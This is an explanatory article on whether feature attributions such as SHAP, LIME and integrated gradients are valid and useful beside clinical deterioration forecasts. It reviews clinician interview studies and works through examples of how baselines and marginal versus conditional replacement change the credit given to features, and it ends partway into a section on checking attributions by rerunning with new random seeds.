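# Feature attributions for single predictions in clinical care: testing whether they are valid and whether they help

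## What a highlighted feature can tell a clinician

Some deterioration alerts on hospital wards show the estimated risk that a patient will get seriously worse in the coming hours, along with the measurements behind that estimate, such as a fast breathing rate or falling blood pressure. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues describe a prototype from Queensland, Australia. It gives up to eight hours' notice that a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning score, a points system for vital signs. The screen shows the patient's vital signs over the past day, a risk score, and three factors ranked by how much each contributed to the risk score.

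Such an alert comes from a risk model, a statistical or machine-learning model that turns a patient's data into the probability of a present or future condition. Each input, such as a blood value, a diagnosis code or a region of an X-ray, is called a feature. The list of factors is called a local explanation because it covers one prediction rather than the model's overall behaviour. The ranking comes from a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered that prediction relative to a reference.

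*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) used SHAP to show clinicians what feature attributions look like. SHAP measures attributions from the average prediction in the data, a reference point that is easy to overlook. Together, the attributions add up to the difference between that average and the patient's own prediction. In an invented example, the average forecast on a ward is 5% and one patient's is 30%. The attributions might be +15 points for breathing rate, +8 for oxygen saturation, +4 for age and −2 for a normal temperature, which add up to the 25-point difference. A screen with room for three factors would drop the temperature, the only factor that lowered the patient's forecast.

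### Three readings of one highlight

If breathing rate is at the top of the list, a clinician can interpret that in three ways, and each interpretation needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim a highlighted feature can support is that the model's output depends on it. If the feature is breathing rate, for example, a different rate would have changed the forecast, with everything else the same. Anyone with access to the model can test this relevance to the model at a desk. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) describes the usual checks, which are masking the highlighted features to see whether the prediction moves substantially, changing the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes too, and entering two nearly identical patients to see whether their attributions are also nearly identical. Such testing is harder than it sounds, because a record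 with one value removed or swapped may describe a patient who could not exist, and the model's response to that record is poor evidence of how it treats real patients.

A clinician can also take a highlighted breathing rate to mean that past patients who breathed this fast deteriorated more often than those who did not. Checking this requires patient records that include outcomes, preferably from the hospital that is considering the alert. The feature's relevance to the model isn't enough, because the model may rely on a feature that was linked to the outcome only where the developers collected their data. A feature can also be linked to the outcome without being highlighted. For example, two kidney values can carry almost the same information, so a model that uses one gains little from the other.

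Which past patients one counts also matters. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, showed SHAP explanations of a predicted risk of death to staff of a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The staff disliked clinically irrelevant reasons. They gave the example of a high predicted risk that came from a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness, in a patient under sedation and paralysing drugs. A low score may well be associated with death across the whole unit, but in sedated children it mostly reflects the effect of the drugs.

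The strongest reading of a highlighted feature is that changing it would help this patient, which is causal relevance for the patient. In the breathing example, acting on that reading could do harm. Giving the patient an opioid would slow their breathing and probably lower the forecast, but the patient may be in more danger than before. Likewise, if the sedation wears off in the Pittsburgh case, the coma score rises but the disease is unchanged. Supporting a causal claim requires changing the feature in patients and comparing outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial, or analysing existing records under assumptions the analysts are prepared to defend. An attribution does neither. Barda and colleagues say they designed their displays for models that rest on statistical associations, not for models that test causal relations.

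### Three uses, and what each one needs

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The clinicians' answers are still a good guide to the uses of a list of the factors driving a prediction. They wanted to compare the model's output with their own judgement, especially where the two disagreed. They also called the factors essential for deciding whether to order more tests, return to the bedside or intervene. The display therefore has to help clinicians judge whether to believe the forecast, decide what to examine next and choose a treatment.

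Judging the forecast depends first on the feature's relevance to the model. Discounting an alert because the highlighted reason seems silly makes sense only if the model relied on that reason. Otherwise, the clinician may dismiss a sound alert. To tell whether a reason is silly or sensible, the clinician also needs to know how the feature relates to the outcome in similar patients, which is ordinary medical knowledge that they mostly already have. The clearest case is a measurement error. If the forecast depends on an oxygen reading from a finger probe that has slipped, the clinician needs to know little more than that the model used the reading.

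When a clinician is deciding what to examine next, a highlighted feature needs to have been associated with the outcome in past patients, but it doesn't need to cause the outcome. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, is an example. "You can't influence it directly", an internist told Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, but a raised value is still a good reason to look at the heart. The feature's relevance to the model still matters somewhat. Without it, the highlight may be sound advice, but a printed checklist could have given the same advice.

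To justify a treatment decision, however, a feature must be causally relevant. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists, nurses and other professionals a forecast of decompensation (a sudden worsening of heart failure) with three kinds of explanation. One cardiologist would use the SHAP bar chart when deciding medication doses and would check for anaemia or iron deficiency. An association is enough to justify that check, but dosing is a treatment decision, and nothing in the chart supports it.

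A cardiologist in the same study recognised this problem in a different display. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest changes to the inputs that would have changed the prediction, and the cardiologist warned that a reader might order a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin, "which wouldn't be the right step". The cardiologist also noted that a sodium value of 155 would be incompatible with life. Haas and colleagues report no such warning about the bar chart, even though it explained the same forecast from the same model and had no more causal content. The reason may be that a table of altered blood values looks more like a treatment plan than a bar chart does.

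### What clinicians ask for

The Toronto interviews, the early reference point, covered ten clinicians, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers asked the intensive-care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The clinicians wanted to see the features behind the individual prediction, the features that matter across all patients, and some measure of how certain the model was. They had little patience for reasons that would not change what they did, such as a highlight on age when the follow-up is the same at every age. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This use should make a buyer uneasy, because a persuasive false highlight justifies a decision just as well as a true one. All ten clinicians already knew something about machine-learning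 tools, and they were reacting to an imagined tool.

In 2019, Barda and colleagues held three focus groups in which 21 nurses and physicians critiqued five prototype displays for a model that used 146 features. The physicians wanted help setting priorities among patients and assessing how each one was doing, and they liked displays they could explore. The nurses wanted to know about important changes and to have information that would help them intervene or justify calling a physician. They tended to prefer simpler, static displays. Both groups relied heavily on context to interpret the attributions. They used the raw values to make sense of features such as "creatinine has risen by more than 0.35 since its minimum", asked which treatments the patient was receiving, and pointed out that a 40% risk means more if one knows the baseline is 2%. The groups came from a single hospital, and the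 study collected opinions of the displays without testing how clinicians made decisions with them.

The more recent Australian interviews, which Rahman and colleagues held in 2024 and published in 2026, were about a problem with attributions: two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction by the same model. The researchers showed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care two patients, each with two competing lists of factors. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the other method's three factors did not include it. For the other patient, both lists included that vital sign, at different ranks.

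The clinicians were mostly unconcerned about differing explanations. Three said that these can lead to the same clinical decision, and six said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Twelve of the 14 saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. This attitude is reasonable for someone who will see the patient anyway, but it also implies that the listed reasons contribute little to the decision.

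Hospitals can't conclude from this study that conflicting explanations are harmless, because every forecast in it was correct. The researchers chose the cases that way to see whether a poor explanation would make people reject a good prediction. The tolerance they found therefore applies only to poor explanations of correct predictions. Explanations matter most when an alarm is false and the clinician needs a reason to doubt it, and nobody in the study faced that situation. Rahman and colleagues call for research on cases where the tool conflicts with the clinician's reasoning.

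The study seems to count an explanation as better when it highlights the vital sign that set off the alarm. But that sign is a fact about the patient, and the model might have reached its correct forecast from some other feature. In that case, a list without that vital sign would describe the model more accurately. The participants' own standard has the same flaw. Twelve of them said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Such agreement is evidence about what the clinician expected. A list of the obvious vital signs will match what most people expect for most deteriorating patients, whatever the model did.

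For the Dutch study *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024 about what a user should know about a model. Interviewees named the source of the training data and whom the data left out, clinically meaningful performance figures, and specific warnings against misuse. Several of these help a clinician decide whether to believe a prediction, and feature attributions don't supply them. However, the interviewers showed documentation for whole models, not reasons for single predictions, so the study can't show which kind of information is more useful. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed the same interviews and found that clinicians cared more about guidance they could act on than about technical transparency, while the experts focused on technical characteristics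 and performance metrics. What clinicians needed also varied with their role and setting, much as it had between nurses and physicians in Pittsburgh.

A recurring demand is that attributions be "actionable". This is fair but risky, because it encourages clinicians to read a highlighted feature as a cause, the reading that attributions support least. A display could prompt a clinician to check the oxygen probe or to raise the patient's haemoglobin, but the second action assumes that haemoglobin affects the outcome.

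### Wanting an explanation and being helped by one

These interviews record what clinicians like, expect or believe they would use. None shows that a display improves care. In the German study, 12 of 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and ten said its explanation matched their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, but most people found the chart intuitive after brief guidance. Clinicians can like a display, read it easily and find that it matches their expectations, yet make the same decisions as before or become more willing to follow a wrong prediction. Röber and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not help people spot incorrect predictions, and a review of 512 articles on explanation methods, almost 60% of which contained no evaluation.

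A hospital therefore has to test the display, starting with whether the highlight is true of the model. Bakumenko and colleagues put these checks before any clinical evaluation, but insist that they don't replace user studies. The checks take few resources and put no patient at risk, and a display that fails them can go back to its developers before any clinician has to evaluate it.

The evidence needed to show that a highlight is true of the patient depends on its intended use. An association that holds among similar patients is enough if the display is meant to direct an examination, but the hospital needs causal evidence if anyone will base treatment on the highlight.

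Once highlights have been shown to be true of both the model and the patient, the next test is whether clinicians decide better with the display than without it, both when the forecast is right and when it is wrong. A true highlight may not improve decisions if, for example, the clinician had already noticed that the patient was breathing fast. The hospital wants better decisions, but this test can't replace the earlier ones. If decisions improve with highlights that are false of the model, the attributions did not inform anyone about the forecast. Perhaps the clinicians simply spent an extra minute looking at the patient, which the hospital could encourage more easily without attributions.

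## Computing an attribution and choosing what replaces a missing feature

To check whether an attribution describes the model correctly, one needs to know how the software computed it. Most methods rerun the model on altered copies of the patient's record and measure how the prediction changes. To find out what breathing rate contributed, for example, the software would ideally run the model without it. But few risk models accept missing values, so the software has to substitute another value, and the attributions depend on that value.

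### The Shapley value

SHAP, the method behind the bar chart that the German heart specialists ranked first, takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when that employee joins, taken over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of employees and the forecast in the place of profit, and called the result SHAP. The share of feature $i$ is

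$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $N$ is the set of all features, and $n$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any set of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is its size. The sigma means that one adds up a term for every such set.
- $v(S)$ is the forecast when only the features in $S$ are known and the rest count as missing.
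- The square bracket is the change in the forecast when feature $i$ joins the set.
- The fraction is a weight. (An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! is 1 by convention.) If the features arrived in random order, the weight would be the probability that exactly the features in $S$ came before $i$.

An invented ward model with two features shows the calculation. The forecast risk in per cent is 5 + 20*L*, where *L* is 1 if the patient's lactate is raised and 0 if it is normal. (Lactate is a blood marker that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen.) The second feature, *R*, records whether the patient is breathing fast, but the model ignores it. Half of all patients have raised lactate, so the average forecast is 15%. Half breathe fast. The two signs usually occur together, with raised lactate in 90% of the patients who breathe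 fast and 10% of the others. One patient has both signs and a forecast of 25%. The task is to divide the 10 points above the average between the two features.

1. Find the forecast for every set of known features. With both known it is 25, and with neither known it is the average, 15. With only lactate known it is 25, because no breathing rate could change it. With only breathing known, lactate needs a stand-in. If the stand-ins come from all patients, half of whom have raised lactate, the forecast averages 15.
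2. Take the differences. Lactate adds 10 points whether it joins the empty set or joins breathing. Breathing adds nothing in either case.
3. Weight the differences and add them up. With two features each weight is ½, so lactate gets +10 and breathing gets 0.

With three features, the weights are ⅓ for joining the empty set, ⅙ for joining each of the two other features alone, and ⅓ for joining both.

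The argument for this formula is a proof that no other rule meets four conditions. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) sets out these conditions for risk models and similar predictors. The shares must add up to the whole difference from the starting forecast. Features that contribute identically must get equal shares. A feature that never changes $v$, the forecast with some features missing, must get zero. If a model averages several smaller models, its attributions must be the average of theirs. All four conditions are about $v$, but the proof does not specify how to compute it.

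The number of possible sets of features doubles with every added feature. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a fall-risk model with 58 features, which form about 288 quadrillion sets. Software therefore samples the sets or uses the structure of the model. One version of SHAP, TreeSHAP, quickly computes exact values for models that combine many decision trees.

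The unit of the attributions also needs checking. Many models compute a score in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the event to the probability of no event) before converting it to a percentage, and SHAP can divide either the score or the percentage among the features. An attribution of +0.64 in log-odds raises one patient's predicted risk from 15% to 25% but another's from 50% to 65%. A display that labels 0.64 as percentage points would be wrong for both patients.

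### Fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME relies on the fact that a complicated model may behave quite simply in the neighbourhood of one patient. The software makes many perturbed copies of the patient's record and runs the risk model on each one. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

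$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the risk model and $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness to patient $x$. $L$ adds up the weighted squared differences between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that grows with the complexity of $g$, which favours short explanations. For text, a perturbed copy is the original with some words deleted. For an image, LIME divides it into patches of neighbouring pixels and overwrites some patches with the average of the surrounding pixels.

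In the lactate example, suppose the copies switch lactate and breathing between the patient's values and normal ones. The forecast is 25 whenever lactate is raised and 5 whenever it is normal, so without a penalty the linear fit gives lactate a coefficient of 20 and breathing 0. The 20 differs from SHAP's 10 because LIME compared the patient with someone whose lactate is normal, while SHAP compared the patient with the average patient, who has an even chance of raised lactate.

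Most risk models aren't linear, so the size of the neighbourhood affects the coefficients. Suppose a model's predicted risk is flat up to 24 breaths a minute and climbs steeply after that. For a patient at 22, copies that stay within one breath of the original give breathing rate a coefficient of zero, but copies that range up to 32 give it a positive one. Neither fit contains a mistake, but a clinician would learn something quite different from each.

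Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. They prove that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and no penalty. This method, Kernel SHAP, works for any model. It gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the patient's features, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient. With LIME's weights, the attributions may not add up to the forecast, so a reader can't treat them as parts of a total.

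### Adding up gradients, and making heatmaps

Attributions for neural networks can also be computed from gradients, without switching features on and off. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and the gradients for all inputs can be computed in one pass. However, gradients taken at the patient's own record can mislead. If the forecast is already 99%, small changes to the inputs barely move it, so the gradients are close to zero even for the features that raised it to 99%.

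Integrated gradients avoids this by starting somewhere else. One chooses a baseline $x'$, such as a record of normal values or a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's actual input $x$. The software computes the gradients at many points along the way, averages them, and multiplies each feature's average by how far that feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

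The symbol $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient, and the integral is the average gradient with respect to feature $i$ along the line. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), reports that this average is typically estimated from 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's forecast and the baseline's. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees.

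Sarpong and Commey show how much attributions depend on the baseline, using a model that multiplies two inputs. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Each input's gradient equals the value of the other input. If the baseline is 0 for both, that value averages ½ along the line from the baseline to the case, so each input gets ½. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the first input doesn't change along the line, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. In a model where two abnormalities raise the risk only in combination, the two baselines would rank the abnormalities differently for the same patient.

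Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use a model that adds two inputs and cubes the sum. With inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and the Shapley formula divides it into 170 and 46. The results differ because integrated gradients moves both inputs from the baseline together, while the Shapley formula switches them on one at a time, and the model's output changes differently in each case.

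With images, the baseline can hide findings. Integrated gradients gives a pixel that is as dark as the baseline an attribution of exactly zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Free air around a collapsed lung appears dark on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline, integrated gradients can't highlight the blackest part of that air, however much the network depends on it.

Occlusion and Grad-CAM are also common for medical images. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, often with grey, and records how far the score for the predicted class falls. Patches that cause a large fall get a strong colour in the saliency map, the heatmap laid over the image. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, whose internal maps each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps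 together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image. The heatmap is coarse because the layer has a low resolution. Grad-CAM doesn't replace any part of the image, so its colours reflect how the score would respond to slight changes in the internal maps, not what the network would have predicted had the coloured region looked healthy.

### Three ways to fill the gap

The simplest way to replace missing features is with a fixed baseline, a single reference record that supplies their values. A fixed baseline is easy to compute and describe, but setting it to all zeros is a poor default because the attributions then depend on how the features are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the developers code men as 0, an all-zeros baseline gives a man's gender an attribution of 0. If they code men as 1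 and adjust the model to make identical predictions, the same man's gender gets −10. An average record avoids that problem, but it may describe someone who is half male and half female.

However, a carefully chosen baseline can be an advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant should use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. The same approach would suit the Toronto clinicians, who had little patience for explanations that highlighted age. A ward could also use the patient's values from the day before as the baseline. The attributions would then divide the change in predicted risk since that day among the features, which is close to what the Pittsburgh nurses wanted to know.

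In marginal replacement, the software fills the gaps with values from one patient in the background data, runs the model, repeats this for other background patients and averages the predictions. The values copied in each run come from a single patient, so they are consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the values kept from the patient on the ward.

The choice of background data can change even the sign of an attribution. In the Scottish study, everyone was over 50 and the average age was 67. Among patients with a low predicted risk, age lowered the prediction up to about 65 and raised it after that. Against a background of all adults, being 60 would probably have raised the prediction instead.

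Conditional replacement fills the gaps only with values that occur in patients who share the known features. If the software knows that the patient is breathing fast, it draws the missing lactate from fast-breathing patients, 90% of whom have raised lactate. The forecast with only breathing known is then 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 23, where marginal replacement gave 15. Nothing else in the calculation changes, yet the credit does:

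| Stand-in for a missing feature | Neither known | Only lactate known | Only breathing known | Both known | Credit to lactate | Credit to breathing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (both normal) | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | +20 | 0 |
| Marginal replacement | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | +10 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 15 | 25 | 23 | 25 | +6 | +4 |

Under conditional replacement, breathing adds 8 points when it is added first and nothing when it is added after lactate, for an average of 4. Lactate adds 10 points when it is added first and 2 when it is added after breathing, for an average of 6. Breathing gets 40% of the credit even though the model ignores it, because it carries information about lactate, which the model uses. If the two signs always occurred together, each would get 5 points.

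Conditional replacement is also much harder to compute. A hospital might have thousands of patients who breathe fast, but few of them will also match on age, temperature and a dozen blood values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that requiring exact matches can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. This happens when every one of the patient's values is unique in the data, as can easily occur with blood results recorded to several decimal places. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first receives the entire attribution, and averaging over the possible orders divides it equally. Accepting near matches avoids this problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

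Other approaches estimate the missing values with a statistical model, for instance by assuming that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables of data for this step. In each case the attributions depend on a second model as well as the risk model, so errors in the second model affect the attributions.

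### The dispute over replacement

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement. Because conditional replacement was hard to compute, they suggested treating the features as independent, which turns the calculation into marginal replacement. Their software therefore departed from their definition whenever features were correlated, as vital signs and blood values usually are. Other researchers then tried to make the software match the definition.

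Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the software was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish a feature of the patient from the number someone enters into the model. The patient's fast breathing and raised lactate may share a cause, such as sepsis, but the number in the breathing field has no influence on the number in the lactate field. To find out how a field affects the output, one should therefore set it and let the other fields vary as they normally would. This is marginal replacement, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the patient. In their main example, a model uses only one of two features that always agree, and conditional replacement gives half the credit to the unused one.

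They also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal attributions came closer to the right answer. These experiments add little to the argument because the right answer was each feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal replacement gives for a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi reached the same objection through the conditions behind the formula. They call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, and they require dummies to get zero. Shapley's own condition requires zero only for a feature that never changes $v$. In the lactate example, breathing is a dummy in the model, but under conditional replacement it moves $v$ from 15 to 23, so Shapley's condition no longer requires it to get zero. The proof that the Shapley formula is the only fair division is still correct, but it doesn't determine which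 $v$ to use.

A test on real data used a linear model trained to predict how diabetes would progress in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional replacement gave credit to the other seven as well. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could see that the feature received credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

The case for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement can create unrealistic records. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that marginal replacement tests the model where there are no real data and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. Frye and colleagues also warned of impossible data points. In the lactate example, half of the copies that keep the patient's raised lactate pair it with normal breathing, a combination found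 in only 5% of patients. This does no harm in the example because the model ignores breathing. A more flexible model might give strange forecasts for combinations it has hardly seen, which would distort the attributions.

The credit for breathing is also meaningful, because conditional attributions measure how much knowing each feature helps an observer anticipate the forecast. Someone who knew nothing about the patient would expect a forecast of 15%, but would be right to expect 23% after learning that the patient breathes fast. Conditional attributions can even help with the forbidden features that worried Sundararajan and Najmi. If a model leaves out ethnicity but uses postcode as a proxy for it, marginal replacement gives ethnicity zero credit, while conditional replacement can reveal the connection.

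Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. They first reproduced the disagreement between the two methods with survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not use body mass index. Marginal replacement gave body mass index no credit, while conditional replacement gave it some and gave the other features less.

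Their example of being true to the model is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, changed up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values, and measured how fast the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected because changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't change its output.

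Their example of being true to the data used real measurements of gene activity in patients with leukaemia. From these they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional attributions spread credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments would rather have the whole group than only the gene the model kept.

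The same study gives a reason not to rely on conditional attributions even for that purpose. Marginal attributions worked about as well when the researchers fitted a model that itself shares weight among similar genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A hospital that wants the screen to highlight both breathing and lactate can likewise ask for a model that uses both, so that the highlight on breathing also correctly reflects what the model uses.

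### Which one belongs beside a patient's forecast

Clinicians use the listed reasons to judge whether to believe a forecast. Under Chen and colleagues' purpose test, marginal replacement is the better choice for this use. Suppose the screen shows the conditional attributions, +6 for lactate and +4 for breathing. A nurse counts the patient's breaths again and finds that the recorded rate was wrong. The team may downgrade the alert, thinking that 4 of the 10 points no longer apply. But the model never used the breathing rate, so the forecast is still 25% with the corrected value.

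Conditional attributions reflect how features are associated with the model's forecast among real patients, not with those patients' outcomes. The +4 for breathing means that patients who breathe fast tend to get higher forecasts from this model. If the model is wrong about lactate, the attribution for breathing will be wrong in the same way, and the calculation uses no outcomes that could correct it. Although conditional attributions look more suitable for deciding what to examine next, comparing the outcomes of past patients who did and did not breathe fast would be simpler and more informative.

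Neither kind of replacement supports a choice of treatment, although some of the vocabulary suggests otherwise. Many researchers follow the argument of Janzing and colleagues and call marginal attributions "interventional", but the intervention only changes the model's input. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" to avoid this ambiguity. Hospitals would do well to use the same word, because a clinician could easily take "interventional" to mean that treating the feature would help. Some versions of Shapley values, including the one that Frye and colleagues propose, build in causal knowledge about the features, but that knowledge has to come from another source.

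Some researchers have looked for a middle way between the marginal and conditional versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the attribution so that both versions fit in one framework. That could help a developer who wants to see how much credit comes from correlations, but it would give a busy clinician more numbers to read. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) takes account of how common each combination of values is, and guarantees a zero attribution only for a feature that affects neither the model's output nor how common the record is. The attributions then add up to a difference in the forecast multiplied by that commonness. A clinician can't read them as shares of the patient's risk, so the method is a poor fit for a bedside chart.

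The name SHAP isn't enough to tell a buyer which replacement a product uses. Sarpong and Commey report that Kernel SHAP uses marginal replacement by default and that TreeSHAP offers two options, which give different attributions when features are correlated. The 2026 work on tabular foundation models describes conditional Shapley values as standard and leaves marginal ones aside. A buyer therefore has to ask the supplier what replaces a missing feature and which patients make up the background data. With marginal replacement, a feature the model doesn't use will get no credit, but the supplier still has to show that the credit for the other features doesn't come from records that no real patient could have.

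## Checking whether a highlight comes from the perturbation

Marginal replacement assigns zero attribution to features the model ignores, but it runs the model on records that combine values from two patients. If the model gives odd forecasts for such records, these distort the attributions, and the clinician sees a highlight that has little to do with how the model treats real patients. This perturbation artefact looks the same as a correct highlight. A developer or a hospital can look for artefacts with the model, a set of patient records and some computing time.

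### How artefacts arise

Software that moves values between records without considering the other features can create impossible patients. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the example of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

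They attribute the damage to extrapolation, which means that the model has to make predictions where it had little or no data to learn from. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two strongly correlated features. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 200 records. For realistic records, the forest's predictions correctly did not depend on the irrelevant feature. But no records had a high value of one feature and a low value of the other, so for those combinations each tree predicted an average of whichever real records its splits led to, and the irrelevant feature affected the result. Shuffling creates many of these combinations, which makes the irrelevant feature look important. Neural networks had a different problem with these combinations, because their predictions varied widely from one trained network to the next.

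A larger simulation had ten features and 2,000 records. Five had equal effects on the outcome, and two of those five were strongly correlated. With forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. With linear models, the order was correct. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the problem arises only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, which is common in practice and true of most clinical risk models.

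They studied how much a feature matters over a whole dataset, and they exempt LIME and gradient methods because they say these work close to real records. Whether that is true of LIME depends on how the software makes its copies. If it switches lactate and breathing separately, a quarter of the copies pair fast breathing with normal lactate, even if that combination is rare on the ward.

Artefacts can arise even when the perturbation creates no impossible patients. Most software samples background patients or sets of features at random, so the attributions partly reflect chance. A baseline chosen without a clinical reason, such as all zeros, can determine which feature ranks first. Correlated features cause artefacts under either kind of replacement, because marginal replacement breaks the correlation and conditional replacement attributes importance to features the model never uses.

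### A second model for the lactate patient

The model in the earlier example (the lactate-only model) did not use breathing rate, so unrealistic records caused no problems. Suppose another developer's model (the combination model) makes the same forecasts but adds 40 points when a patient breathes fast and has normal lactate.

| Lactate | Breathing | Share of patients | Lactate-only model | Combination model |
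|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Fast | 45% | 25 | 25 |
| Raised | Normal | 5% | 25 | 25 |
| Normal | Fast | 5% | 5 | 45 |
| Normal | Normal | 45% | 5 | 5 |

The models agree on 95% of patients, including the patient with both signs, whose forecast is 25% in each. The combination model's average forecast is 0.45 × 25 + 0.05 × 25 + 0.05 × 45 + 0.45 × 5 = 17, which leaves 8 points to divide. With only lactate known, the forecast is 25 at any breathing rate. With only breathing known, it depends on the stand-ins for lactate:

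- Marginal replacement draws them from all patients, half of whom have raised lactate, so the forecast is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 45 = 35. Lactate gets ½(25 − 17) + ½(25 − 35) = −1, and breathing gets ½(35 − 17) + ½(25 − 25) = +9.
- Conditional replacement draws them from fast-breathing patients, 90% of whom have raised lactate, so the forecast is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 45 = 27. Lactate gets ½(25 − 17) + ½(25 − 27) = +3, and breathing gets ½(27 − 17) + ½(25 − 25) = +5.

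| Stand-in for a missing feature | Lactate-only model (lactate, breathing) | Combination model (lactate, breathing) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (both normal) | +20, 0 | 0, +20 |
| Marginal replacement | +10, 0 | −1, +9 |
| Conditional replacement | +6, +4 | +3, +5 |

The extra 40 points apply to only one patient in 20, and not to this one. Yet they raise the credit for breathing by 9 points under marginal replacement, compared with 1 point under conditional replacement. This is because half of the marginal copies that keep the fast breathing have normal lactate, while only a tenth of real patients with fast breathing do.

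Only part of the +9 is an artefact, because the combination model's forecast does depend on breathing in some real patients. To isolate the artefact, suppose the two signs always occurred together. The two models would then give the same forecast for every patient who could exist. Marginal replacement would still give (+10, 0) for the lactate-only model and (0, +10) for the combination model, and the entire difference would come from patients who can't exist. Conditional replacement would give (+5, +5) for both models.

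### Rerun the calculation

The easiest check is to run the same explanation again with new random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws. The explanation fails the check if the features it shows change.

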